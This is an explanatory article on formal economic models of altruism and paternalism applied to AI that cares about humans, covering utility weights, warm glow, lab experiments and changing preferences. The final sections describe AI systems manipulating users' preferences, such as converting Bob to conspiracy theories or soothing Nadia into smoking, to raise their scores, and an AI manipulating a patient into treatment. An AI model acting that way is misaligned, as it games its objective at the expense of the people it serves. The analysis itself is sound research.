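# Non-paternalistic altruism as a formal model of an AI that cares about humans

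## How is care for another person written as a utility function?

In economics, a non-paternalistic altruist cares about another person and follows that person's own ranking of outcomes for their life. A non-paternalistic parent who gives a grown child money wants the child to spend it on whatever the child values most, while a paternalistic parent might want it spent on tuition. Economists began to write such concern into their equations in the 1970s, mainly to study families and charity. The same equations can describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has a goal of its own and also cares about the people its actions affect. We can use them to ask, for example, exactly how strongly the system must care before people do well, or whether its help changes how hard people work.

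### Preferences and utility numbers

An agent's preferences are a ranking of outcomes. Economists usually require the ranking to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility function is ordinal, and 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences.

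In a cardinal utility function, the size of the gaps between utilities matters too. Gambles are one way to measure these gaps. We can assign tea a utility of 1 and water 0, then offer the person a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability p and water otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

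Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen wanted to drop cardinal utility in the 1930s to get rid of that idea. The gamble method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, made the sizes of differences in utility meaningful again without treating utility as pleasure. The theorist starts with a person's preferences and constructs numbers to fit them.

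Ordinal utility, which only ranks options, is enough to describe one person's choices among certain outcomes, but not enough once one person's utility depends on another's. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) gives an example with a parent, a child and two options. Leaving the child aside, the parent values the first option at 1 and the second at 0. The child prefers the second. The parent adds the child's utility to its own value for each option and picks the one with the larger total.

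- If the child's utilities are −½ and 0, the totals are ½ and 0, and the parent picks the first option.
- If the child's utilities are −2 and 0, the totals are −1 and 0, and the parent picks the second.

Both pairs of numbers express the same ranking by the child. An altruist who knew only the ranking could not tell which option to choose.

### The altruism weight

The simplest way to combine the two utilities is a weighted average:

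U = (1 − α)G + αu

Here G measures how well an outcome serves the carer's own goal, u is the other person's utility, and U is what the carer maximises. The altruism weight α, from 0 to 1, is u's share of the total weight. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses this form for the payoff of an AI that divides resources with humanity.

With α = 0, Mohseni's AI gives humans resources only in exchange for what they supply. With any α above 0, the human payoff is also part of the AI's own, which gives it a second motive that Mohseni calls care. At α = 1, the AI has no separate goal and chooses whatever the person would choose. Between these extremes, α sets the rate at which the AI trades G for u. It gives up one unit of G whenever doing so gains the person more than (1 − α)/α units of u, which is nine units at α = 0.1, one at α = 0.5 and a ninth of a unit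 at α = 0.9.

Dziewulski and Woźny say that altruism entered formal economics in the 1970s, with work by Theodore Bergstrom, Gary Becker and David Collard. Some economists had put other people's characteristics into utility functions around 1900 but did nothing with them, according to Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974). In Becker's model of the family, one member's utility depends on another's welfare, and the first can transfer money to the second. The giver keeps transferring money until another dollar would add equally to the giver's utility whichever of the two spent it. Becker allowed any utility function that rises with the other person's welfare, so the weighted average is a special case.

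Including the other person's utility in the formula, rather than their diet or bank balance, is a strong assumption. As Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism*, it implies that the altruist wants for the beneficiary whatever the beneficiary wants. The formula therefore doesn't describe someone who wants a child to have what the child *ought* to want.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an altruist has 100 units of something useful, gives x of them to one person and keeps the rest. Both have logarithmic utility, so the altruist gets G = ln(100 − x) from what it keeps and the person gets u = ln x. Each doubling adds the same amount of utility, so one more unit matters much more to someone who has little than to someone who has plenty.

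Giving one more unit raises the person's part of U by about α/x and lowers the altruist's own part by about (1 − α)/(100 − x). The altruist keeps giving while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops when the two are equal:

α/x = (1 − α)/(100 − x), which gives x = 100α.

At α = 0.1 the person receives 10 units and the altruist keeps 90. At α = 0.4 the person receives 40 and the altruist keeps 60. In the second case, the last unit given is worth 0.4/40 = 0.01 to the altruist, the same as the last unit kept (0.6/60), which confirms that the split is optimal.

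The gift is proportional to α because the utility functions are logarithmic. With other functions it need not be, and an altruist with a low α may give nothing. That can happen even with logarithms if the person already owns something. Suppose the person starts with 20 of the 100 units and the altruist with 80. The altruist cares about what the person ends up with, so its target for the person is still 100α. At α = 0.4 it gives 20 units to bring the person to 40. At α = 0.1 the target is 10, which the person already exceeds, so the altruist gives nothing. Becker proved more generally that, as long as the altruist gives something, what each party ends up with depends only on their combined total. Moving units from the altruist to the person beforehand therefore reduces the gift by the same amount, and vice versa.

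A weight of 0.4 also has no meaning until the units of G and u are fixed. Measuring the person's utility as 2 ln x instead of ln x leaves all their choices the same, including those among gambles, but raises the gift at α = 0.4 from 40 units to about 57. Mohseni makes the same point about the AI model and therefore draws mostly qualitative conclusions about α. This dependence on units limits any attempt to certify that an AI "has an α of 0.9".

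Once the units are fixed, α can be used to compare carers, because a higher α never leads to a choice that the person cared for likes less. Dziewulski and Woźny build on this to give a definition that needs no utility numbers. Roughly, one decision-maker is more altruistic than another if the affected person always finds the first one's choices at least as good, whatever that person's preferences are and whatever options are available.

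### Warm glow

People also give for reasons other than the recipient's welfare. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a "warm glow", meaning the pleasure of giving as such. To model it, economists enter the size of the giver's own gift as a separate item in the utility function. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a logarithmic version that extends the 100-unit example. If k is what the giver keeps, r what the recipient ends up with from all sources, and g the giver's own gift, then

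U = (1 − α − β) ln k + α ln r + β ln g

where β is the strength of the warm glow. With β = 0 this is the earlier example again.

Care and warm glow usually both favor giving, but only warm glow does so when the gift makes no difference to the recipient. Suppose a third party has promised to bring the person's total to exactly 40 units, and gives one unit less for every unit the altruist gives. An altruist with α = 0.4 and no warm glow gives nothing, because the person will have 40 units in any case. If β is 0.1 instead of zero, the altruist gives about 17 of its 100 units.

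Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, ran nearly this experiment with 144 participants at an American university. Each participant chose a charity to receive $10 from the experimenters ($15 in the last session), received the same amount personally, and could give any of it to the charity. The experimenters told participants that they would cut their own contribution by whatever the participant gave, so the charity would receive the same total. About 57% gave anyway, and the average gift across all participants was 20% of the money they had. This is decent evidence that warm glow exists but not a clean measure of it, because, as Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge, some participants may have wanted to save the experimenters money or may have guessed that the experimenters hoped they would give.

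The evidence is mixed on how much of ordinary giving is warm glow. Becker considered a model in which the gift is simply another good that the giver enjoys. He rejected it because it gives no reason for people to give less when recipients grow richer, and American data from 1929 to 1966 showed that they did. Later field studies suggested that warm glow does matter. A pure altruist who pays a dollar more in tax for a cause should give that cause a dollar less, but real donors cut their giving by far less than that. Andreoni developed his mixed model in response to this finding.

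Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues designed an experiment to separate altruism from warm glow. They paired each participant with a child whose home a fire had badly damaged. The participant could pay for books that the American Red Cross would give to the child, and the experimenters were the only other source of money for those books. The experimenters then moved money from the participant's own funds to the child and measured how much the participant's gift fell. Each dollar moved reduced the gift by 97 cents when the experimenters' contribution was small and by 82 cents when it was large. If participants had given only from care, the gift would have fallen by a full dollar both times, so warm glow was present. On average, though, its weight was less than one-twentieth of the weight on altruism. Nine per cent of participants gave from warm glow alone, and the rest divided about equally between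 pure altruists and people with both motives. A single child with a known need is a favourable setting for altruism, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues do not extend the result to every kind of charity.

The distinction also applies to machines. An AI tutor with a large β and a small α would keep giving lessons to a student who had stopped learning from them.

### The Pareto principle

The Pareto principle is that if everyone concerned prefers one outcome to another, the first should be chosen. An agent whose utility function has the weighted form obeys this principle, because if both G and u are higher in one outcome than in another, U is higher too. This is true for every α from 0 to 1, whatever the units of G and u.

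Dziewulski and Woźny show that the converse also holds. They give the decision-maker "core preferences", which it would follow if nobody else were affected, and a rule for how its objective changes with the preferences of the person it meets. They call the decision-maker altruistic if it is more altruistic, in their sense, than an agent who follows the same core preferences whatever the other person wants. They prove that the altruistic decision-makers are exactly those that obey the Pareto principle with respect to the core preferences and the other person's, so they depart from one set of preferences only where the two conflict.

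This principle is easy to satisfy. Even an agent with α = 0 satisfies it, because it never acts against its own goal and so never rejects something that both sides want. In the 100-unit example, the principle rules out only throwing units away, because every unit the person gains is a unit the altruist loses. Resolving that conflict requires α.

### The form applied to an AI

For questions about AI, the model is mainly useful for separating three things that are easily confused when people call a system "caring" or "aligned". The first is what the AI cares about, which could be the person's own utility u or a stand-in such as their health or the ratings they leave. The second is how much it cares, which is α. The third is how people respond, which the first two don't determine. Someone who knows that an AI will top them up to 40 units may make different plans from someone who doesn't, so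 an AI with the right u and a high α could still produce a poor outcome. People's responses can also help, since Becker argued that an altruist's transfers give even selfish relatives a reason to serve the whole family's interest.

The model describes choices and makes no claim about feelings, whereas altruism in ordinary speech is a matter of motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) defines it as acting from a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. The entry also examines an old argument that nobody does this: every desire is like hunger, so a person who gives a present is really after the satisfaction of seeing the other pleased. Placing u inside the altruist's own U does not concede this argument, because U only records which outcomes the agent would choose over others. The formula also fits the entry's counterexample, a parent who sets money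 aside so that the children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will never enjoy the result, but still ranks the outcomes and acts on the ranking.

Mohseni likewise treats an AI system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and the formal model requires only that the system act as if it pursues goals. Researchers can then estimate the weights from behaviour, as they do for people. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played bargaining and trust games over fifty sessions. Its estimated aversion to coming out ahead of the other player was 0.67, against 0.24 for humans. Economists call this number "guilt", but the estimate doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o feels any. Guilt is a different parameter from α. A high α would be harder to establish, because an AI that cares about people behaves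 the same as one that merely values the act of helping, unless the test includes a case where helping does no good.

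## What separates respecting people's valuations from judging their good for them?

A paternalistic altruist wants another person's life to go well by the altruist's own standard, or puts extra value on particular things in that life, such as health or schooling. A non-paternalistic altruist follows the person's own ranking. Both can be generous and have the same altruism weight, but that weight multiplies the altruist's valuation of the person's life in the first case and the person's own valuation in the second.

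### The two objectives

Let x describe everything that happens to a person, and let u(x) be the person's own utility from it. The caring part of a non-paternalist's objective has the form

W(u(x))

where W rises with u. In the weighted average (1 − α)G + αu, the caring part is αu. A strict paternalist replaces u(x) with its own ranking of outcomes for the person, J(x), and maximises (1 − α)G + αJ.

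We can test for paternalism by looking at cases where a person is indifferent between two outcomes. In such cases, u is the same for both outcomes, so W(u) is too. A non-paternalist's care then gives it no reason to prefer either one, and any preference it has must come from its own goal G. For example, a father who wants his grown daughter to spend her evenings on chess rather than television, when she doesn't mind which, fails the test unless he has a reason of his own, such as the television disturbing him.

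Paternalism also differs from self-interest. Someone who takes the last slice of cake because they want it is acting on G, while someone who hides it for the other person's own good is acting on J.

A carer can overrule a person's choice about a gamble even if its function W(u) always rises with the person's utility u. Suppose a person can have a utility of 0.45 for certain, or flip a coin for a utility of 0 or 1. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, so the person takes it. A carer that uses W(u) = √u and averages over the possible results scores the certain option at 0.67 and the coin flip at 0.5, so it refuses the gamble on the person's behalf. To respect the person's valuation, the carer has to apply W to the person's expected utility for the whole gamble, which gives √0.5, or about 0.71. Being more cautious on someone's behalf than they would be is therefore a form of paternalism,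 and a designer could easily build it into a machine by accident.

### Vegetables and everything else

Suppose a carer has 100 units of money to spend on a person, who uses v units for vegetables and r units for everything else. The person's utility and the carer's ranking on the person's behalf are

u = 0.2 ln v + 0.8 ln r

J = 0.6 ln v + 0.4 ln r

When utility is logarithmic, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. The person would spend 20 units on vegetables and 80 on everything else, while the paternalist would spend 60 on vegetables and 40 on everything else. A non-paternalist would give the person the money or, if it had to do the shopping itself, spend 20 and 80 as the person would.

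The paternalist's 60/40 basket gives the person a utility of 0.2 ln 60 + 0.8 ln 40, or about 3.77. With m units of cash, they would split the money 20:80 and get a utility of ln m − 0.50. These are equal when m is about 71.5, so a gift that cost 100 units is worth only about 71.5 units of cash to them. The same calculation with J gives the carer's valuation of each basket.

| Vegetables / everything else | Worth to the person, in cash | Worth by the carer's ranking |
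|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 100 | 68.3 |
| 40 / 60 | 91.3 | 92.2 |
| 60 / 40 | 71.5 | 100 |

The middle basket is what a carer would buy if it gave u and J equal weight. It leaves the person about 9 units worse off than their own preferred basket, whereas the carer's favourite leaves them more than 28 units worse off. Mild paternalism does little harm here because the harm grows slowly at first, then faster as the carer moves further from the person's preferred basket.

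We can also apply the indifference test, since the person is indifferent between the 60/40 basket and 71.5 units of cash. A non-paternalist has no reason to prefer either for the person's sake, so it chooses cash and keeps 28.5 units for its own goal. A paternalist values the cash less than half as much as the basket, because the person would spend only 14.3 units of it on vegetables.

The difference also matters for markets. The basic theorems of welfare economics give conditions under which competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. *Non-Paternalism and the Basic Theorems of Welfare Economics* (Archibald and Donaldson, 1976) examines the connection between these theorems and non-paternalism. Our example shows why they are connected. If a person who buys 20 and 80 moves one more unit to vegetables, they lose the equivalent of 0.03 units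 of cash, and the paternalist gains about 1.7 by its own ranking. A non-paternalist has no reason to pay for this change, but a paternalist who cared enough could pay the person to make it and leave both better off, so a market without such payments from the paternalist misses a possible improvement.

### Gifts with strings attached

Paternalists can also care about what people want. According to *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity* (1994), in 1988 Robert Pollak extended Becker's model of the family by letting the child's consumption of certain goods enter the parent's utility function alongside the child's own utility. Pollak's parent wants the child to be satisfied and, separately, to eat vegetables. An AI's preferences would have the same structure if it gave people's safety some extra weight on top of their own utility.

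We can write this parent's caring part as u + β ln v, where β is the strength of the extra concern. At β = 1 this equals 1.2 ln v + 0.8 ln r, which is exactly twice J. Pollak's parent therefore buys this child 60 units of v and 40 of r. The strict paternalist buys the same amounts, so we can't distinguish the two by what they buy for this child. We can if the child has other tastes. For a child who would spend 80 of the 100 units on vegetables, the strict paternalist still buys 60, while Pollak's parent buys 90.

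Pollak used the model to explain tied transfers, which are gifts restricted to a particular purpose, such as tuition. He argued that only paternalistic preferences could account for them, since a parent who cared about u alone would give cash. Bruce and Waldman disagreed, arguing in *Transfers in Kind* that such gifts can be efficient and non-paternalistic. For example, a parent might tie a gift to keep the child from relying on future help.

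A tied gift may also lead the recipient to consume the same things as a cash gift would. Suppose the person in our example has 100 units of their own and receives a voucher for 20 units of vegetables. With 120 units in all they would want 24 units of vegetables, so they use the voucher and buy four more. If they can't sell the voucher, it changes their diet, compared with cash, only when it is worth more than 25 units.

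### Altruism as a response to preferences

Pollak's parent and the strict paternalist differ in how they respond to different children. Dziewulski and Woźny build their theory on such responses. They represent a carer as a function that takes the other person's preferences as input and returns the preferences the carer acts on when dealing with that person.

- A conformist adopts the other person's preferences unchanged.
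- A contrarian reverses them.
- A paternalist acts on the same preferences whoever the other person is, so the function is constant.

By this definition, Pollak's parent is not a paternalist, because the parent buys different baskets for different children. But the definition does cover people who are simply selfish, and Dziewulski and Woźny use "egocentric" and "paternalistic" interchangeably. Someone with fixed views about your diet and someone who never thinks about you both act without regard to your preferences.

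The conformist is more altruistic than any other carer, in the sense that the person affected always likes its choices at least as much. If people's tastes vary enough, two different paternalists can't be ranked this way. Suppose one carer always buys 10 units of vegetables and another always buys 60. Our person, who wants 20, prefers the first, but somebody who wants 60 prefers the second. This holds even if one carer knows far more about nutrition, because the ranking depends only on what the people affected prefer.

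The theorem equating altruism with the Pareto principle doesn't separate respect from judgement, because a carer's core preferences may include views about how other people should live. Suppose the core preferences are J. Any move between baskets in the range from 20/80 to 60/40 is then better by one ranking and worse by the other, so the principle allows every basket in that range, and a carer who always buys 60/40 counts as an altruist. If the core preferences are instead G, and the contents of a basket that costs 100 units don't affect the carer's own goal, then switching from 60/40 to 20/80 helps the person without setting back that goal, so a carer who prefers 60/40 violates the principle. An altruist is non-paternalistic only if its core preferences contain no view about the other person's life.

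Even a constant function counts as altruistic under the theorem. It also counts as "antagonistic", Dziewulski and Woźny's term for a carer that departs from its core preferences only to make the other person worse off, because a carer with a constant function never departs from those preferences. They show that only constant functions are both.

A further result lets an observer test for altruism without knowing the carer's core preferences. If an altruist chooses A over B for someone who prefers B, it must also choose A over B for everyone who prefers A. An AI adviser that steered bold clients into safe funds and cautious clients into risky ones would fail this test. One that steered everyone into safe funds could pass, which again shows how much paternalism the definition allows.

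The size of a gift is a less reliable sign of altruism. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that if two altruists have the same core preferences, the more altruistic one gives at least as much money as the other. But a spiteful donor may also give a lot if the recipient would feel terrible about receiving it.

All of this works with rankings alone, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of utility numbers. For a carer that needs some way to add up two rankings, Dziewulski and Woźny suggest a Borda count, which scores an option by how many options each party ranks at or below it. With only 20/80 and 60/40 available, each basket gets two points from one party and one from the other, so they tie. The tie breaks if we add a third basket that neither party would choose:

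- With 5/95 added, 20/80 wins by five points to four.
- With 90/10 added, 60/40 wins by five points to four.

The count doesn't require utility numbers, but its result depends on which options are listed. Dziewulski and Woźny acknowledge that any way of turning preferences into numbers affects the outcome.

They also assume that the carer knows the other person's preferences exactly, that those preferences rank every pair of options, and that the other person does nothing in response. These are all strong assumptions to make for an AI. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, reject the idea that one scale can rank everything in a life. They object that a utility function treats every trade-off as acceptable, including trading a basic right for money. Their model describes a person by what they are able to do and be, such as reading or living safely in a two-storey house.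 In this model, people have a claim to a basic minimum in each area of life, and an AI counts as assisting them only if it helps them pursue a life plan of their own.

London and Heidari also oppose unjustified paternalism, so rejecting u doesn't commit anyone to J. Their minimum is compatible with non-paternalism as long as people may decline to use it. A carer who insisted that people use it would act much like Pollak's parent.

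### Why people restrict one another's choices

People who make decisions for others usually have to guess what those others want, and they often guess by consulting their own tastes. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) studied this with 303 carers in a Cologne laboratory. Each carer saw menus of three options for another participant, who would receive one sum that day and another six months later. Options that paid more that day paid less in total. One menu offered €0 now and €15 later, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later.

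Carers could remove one or two options from each menu. They could also send advice, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion. Carers' pay didn't depend on their choices for the other person.

The carers removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% of carers never removed anything. When carers did impose a restriction, they said it left the other person better off in 65% of cases and worse off in about a quarter, so benevolence doesn't explain every restriction.

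These carers did adjust their choices when, in another part of the experiment, they learned how the other person had described themselves. They set the limit on early money about €0.31 lower for an impatient person who often regretted being impatient than for one who was happy that way. This response was modest, since the largest early payment on that menu was €5.

Ambuehl and colleagues then asked where the carers' standards came from. A smoker who wishes she could quit might want to keep cigarettes from others because she expects them to share her weakness. If carers think like this, the least patient should be the strictest about patience. A non-smoker might want the same restriction because he thinks everyone should live as he does, in which case the most patient carers should be the strictest. The experimenters had measured each carer's own patience online several days earlier, using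 a different kind of question.

The results fit the non-smoker example. Among carers who imposed restrictions, the most patient set the limit on early money about €1.04 lower than the least patient, a fifth of the largest possible difference. Carers also overestimated how similar other people were to them. The least patient expected others to take about €1.30 more early money than the most patient expected. As a result, 29.5% of the most patient quarter of carers underestimated how many people their restriction would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

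This part of the evidence is a correlation, because the experiment didn't vary the carers' patience. The impatient options were also so costly that a carer might reasonably have thought that preferring them was a mistake. One variation in the design suggests that disapproval of impatience did matter. In it, both payments came on the same day, but one was in a made-up currency whose exchange rate only the recipient knew, so carers had no grounds for disapproving of anyone's preferences. The share of decisions in which carers restricted the options and called this helpful fell from 26% to 11.7%.

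When the experimenters required every carer to pick a single option for the other person, the link between carers' own patience and their picks was about as strong in the whole group as among only those who had removed options. This suggests that the carers who never removed an option had similar views about what was good for people but were unwilling to impose them. Leaving people free to choose therefore doesn't guarantee that a carer will follow their valuations when it has to decide for them, as an AI acting on a user's behalf often must.

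### When carers know what the person wants

If people judge what is good for others by their own tastes only because they don't know what the others want, they should stop once they are told. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested this with 600 students in Cologne and Maastricht. A carer, who knew the odds, could either let another participant choose between €15 for certain and an 80% chance of €20, or impose one of the two options.

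When the other person didn't know the odds, 22% of carers imposed an option, compared with fewer than 8% when the person did know them. Given the chance to tell another participant the odds, about 80% of carers did so. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to share the odds if they believed that ignorance would push people towards the option the carer preferred. People can act paternalistically by withholding information as well as by removing an option.

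In the most informative case, the other person didn't know the odds, but the carer knew which option that person would choose if they knew them. A non-paternalist who wants to impose something should impose that option. Of the 600 carers, 188 imposed something. Knowing that the other person would have chosen the certain €15 made these carers about 25 percentage points more likely to impose it.

But carers also seem to have given weight to their own preferences. Grossmann fitted a model in which the carer puts one weight on their own preference and the rest on the other person's, so a non-paternalist would put zero weight on their own. The estimate was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Given the randomness in the fitted model, this implies that a carer who disagreed with the other person would impose that person's preferred option only about 53% of the time. A simpler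 analysis gives weaker evidence. In it, the carer's own preference shifted the decision by about 13 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some carers went against both their own preference and the other person's. When both preferred the certain €15, the carer imposed it in 43 of 54 cases. When both preferred the lottery, the carer imposed it in only 12 of 23 cases, and the other 11 carers chose something that neither person preferred. This violates the Pareto principle if we take the carers' choices for themselves as their core preferences. The difference was statistically significant, but the numbers are small and Grossmann had not planned the comparison. Grossmann suggests that carers may have feared regret, since a carer who imposes a lottery is responsible if it pays nothing. This would be the same extra caution on another's behalf that √u produced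 in the coin-flip example.

The 412 carers who imposed nothing are also puzzling, because they could have given the other person what that person would have chosen with full information, but instead let them choose without knowing the odds. If the other person cares only about the money, imposing that option is at least as good for them, so a non-paternalist should do it. Leaving the decision to them makes sense for a non-paternalist if people also value making their own choices. Then u(x) has to depend on who made the decision as well as what the person received.

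## Which valuations count when people err or can be influenced?

A non-paternalistic AI gives weight to the person's own utility, u. This is straightforward if the person has one settled ranking of outcomes, but people buy things they say they don't want, regret their choices, act on false beliefs and change their minds, sometimes because of the adviser they are consulting. A designer therefore has to decide what the AI should treat as evidence of u, and which moment in the person's life it should take u from.

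### Five readings of one smoker's wishes

Suppose Nadia, a longtime smoker, has an AI that does her shopping. On Monday she tells it she is quitting and that it should refuse if she orders cigarettes. On Thursday night she orders a pack.

| Evidence of what Nadia values | What the AI does on Thursday |
|---|---|
| What she chooses (a pack on nine evenings out of ten) | Places the order |
| What she says | Refuses if it follows Monday's request, orders if it follows Thursday's |
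| What she approves of afterwards | Refuses if she will later be a grateful ex-smoker, orders if she will be a resentful smoker |
| What she would want if informed | Refuses if better information would change her mind |
| What she feels | Orders if only tonight's relief counts, but may refuse if the next ten years count |

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds problems with every item on a similar list. Economists mostly rely on choices, which they call revealed preferences. But people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience. People who have had little to hope for may also learn to want less. And choices provide little evidence of what people want in situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies.

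Treating bad choices as random slips doesn't solve the problem. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers commonly assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(r × U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and r measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. If Nadia buys cigarettes on 90% of evenings, then

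U(buy) − U(don't buy) = ln(0.9/0.1)/r ≈ 2.2/r

which is positive for every positive r. The model can explain the tenth evening as a mistake, but never the other nine. If r can be negative, the same purchases also fit someone who hates cigarettes and reliably picks what she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. That would probably favour Monday's request.

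Statements have their own problems, because what people say they prefer depends on how they are asked. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review the evidence in *Constructive Alignment*. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were identical. Stated preferences also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

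### Correcting mistakes

Acting on what people would want if they were informed seems to fix their mistakes without imposing anyone else's values. To test this, suppose that Nadia gets 10 units of pleasure from a cigarette and puts the later harm at 30, but gives anything in the future a fifth of its full weight. On Monday, when the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, she compares 2 with 6 and decides to quit. On Thursday, when the pleasure is immediate, she compares 10 with 6 and orders a pack. According to Kanwal and Tran, people commonly plan to wait while both options are distant, then give in when one is close.

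If the true harm is 40, an informed Nadia compares 10 with 8, which is one fifth of 40, and still orders on Thursday. Learning the true harm changes her decision only if it is above 50. Otherwise, the AI can justify refusing only by correcting the weight of one fifth, which is part of what she cares about rather than a belief. A designer who decides how much her future *should* matter to her has replaced u with J, the carer's own ranking on her behalf.

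*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument more generally. Theorists have proposed "laundering" preferences to remove biases, or ignoring choices people make under conditions such as addiction. But someone has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't contain the answer.

An AI could correct people's beliefs and leave their aims alone. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind people's preferences, and that it may reduce them where the evidence is reliable. Their rule doesn't extend to moral disagreements. Nadia's AI would tell her that the harm is 40 and then place the order. This leaves the decision with her, which is an advantage over acting on her supposed informed preferences without telling her anything. But the AI still chooses which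 facts to mention, how often and in what terms, and the survival-rate experiment suggests that equally true descriptions can lead to different choices. The rule also does nothing for someone who knows the facts and wants help with her own impatience.

Random mistakes are easier to correct without interfering with anyone's aims. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that makes a shortlist for a person who can't always recognise what they like best. Suppose a driver prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but mixes up the first two 10% of the time. An algorithm with exactly the same ranking would shortlist routes 1 and 2, leaving her just as likely to make the mistake. Shortlisting routes 1 and 3 prevents it, so she does better by her own ranking and still makes the final choice. However, the algorithm has to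 remove the right option, because a shortlist of routes 2 and 3 would guarantee that she missed the best one. The carers in the Cologne experiment could easily have made that error, since they tended to judge others' options by their own tastes.

Another option is to limit the AI to corrections the person would endorse. Nadia's example supports this limit well, because on Monday she asked the AI to overrule her on Thursday. When the AI refuses her Thursday order, it enforces one of her own valuations over another. Endorsement is a much weaker safeguard when the person hasn't given it and the AI only imagines that they would.

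*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) describes a patient who refuses a treatment because they fear the pain, even though they know it would be good for them overall. An AI that serves the patient's preferences over whole lives might conclude that they "really want" the treatment, and force or manipulate them into it. Wright, who follows Kant, thinks the AI should first respect the refusal and then help the patient with the fear. A defender of utility functions can reply that u may include a strong dislike of manipulation. Wright answers that the AI would then, at best, treat the patient like a child who won't take medicine, and would value their agreement only as a means to the treatment. The formula partly supports Wright, since a large enough gain in health outweighs any finite dislike of being overruled.

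### Changing the person instead of the world

An AI can also change u. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on what they get, x, compared with what they expect, h:

u = ln(x/h) = ln x − ln h

Doubling what the person gets, from 40 units to 80, adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Halving what they expect adds the same amount, and the AI may be able to do that just by talking to them. The altruist who divides 100 units still gives 100α of them, because h doesn't affect the best split. But it also has a reason to lower the person's expectations, and the higher α is, the more it would give up to do so, which means that making the AI more altruistic makes this problem worse.

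*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model in which an AI's actions can change a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. How the person scores the AI's actions depends on their state of mind at the time. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because his later scores outweigh the initial loss.

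They also prove a theorem for a person with two possible states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change, because any loss in score from making the change is temporary while the gain continues. The condition doesn't depend on whether the change is good, so it can apply both to teaching someone to love music and to drawing them into a conspiracy theory.

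Planning over a shorter period prevents only some of this influence. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's score immediately and damages their trust only later, so a short-sighted AI would choose it even though a far-sighted one might not.

### Earlier and later selves

If an AI can change what someone wants, it matters whether we judge the result by what they wanted before or after. Suppose Nadia's AI can take one of four approaches each week. If it soothes her worries about smoking, then after a week she becomes a contented smoker for good. The other approaches leave her wanting to quit. Her two possible selves would rate each approach out of ten as follows:

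| The AI's approach | Nadia who wants to quit | Nadia the contented smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 7 |
| Help her quit | 7 | 3 |
| Soothe her worries | 2 | 9 |
| Arrange health checks | 6 | 8 |

Over ten weeks, the best approach depends on whose ratings the AI uses:

- If it uses her rating at the time, soothing scores 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 and helping her quit scores 70, so it soothes her.
- If the Nadia of week ten rates all ten weeks, soothing scores 90 and helping her quit still scores 70, so it soothes her.
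- If the Nadia of week one rates all ten weeks, helping her quit scores 70 and soothing scores 20, so it helps her quit.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble these rules. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are closest to using ratings at the time, while chatbot training based on people's judgements of finished responses is closest to using final ratings.

Nadia's initial ratings give the most appealing answer here, but initial preferences don't always do so. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he became one. An AI that followed his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that followed a client's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would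 otherwise have come to question.

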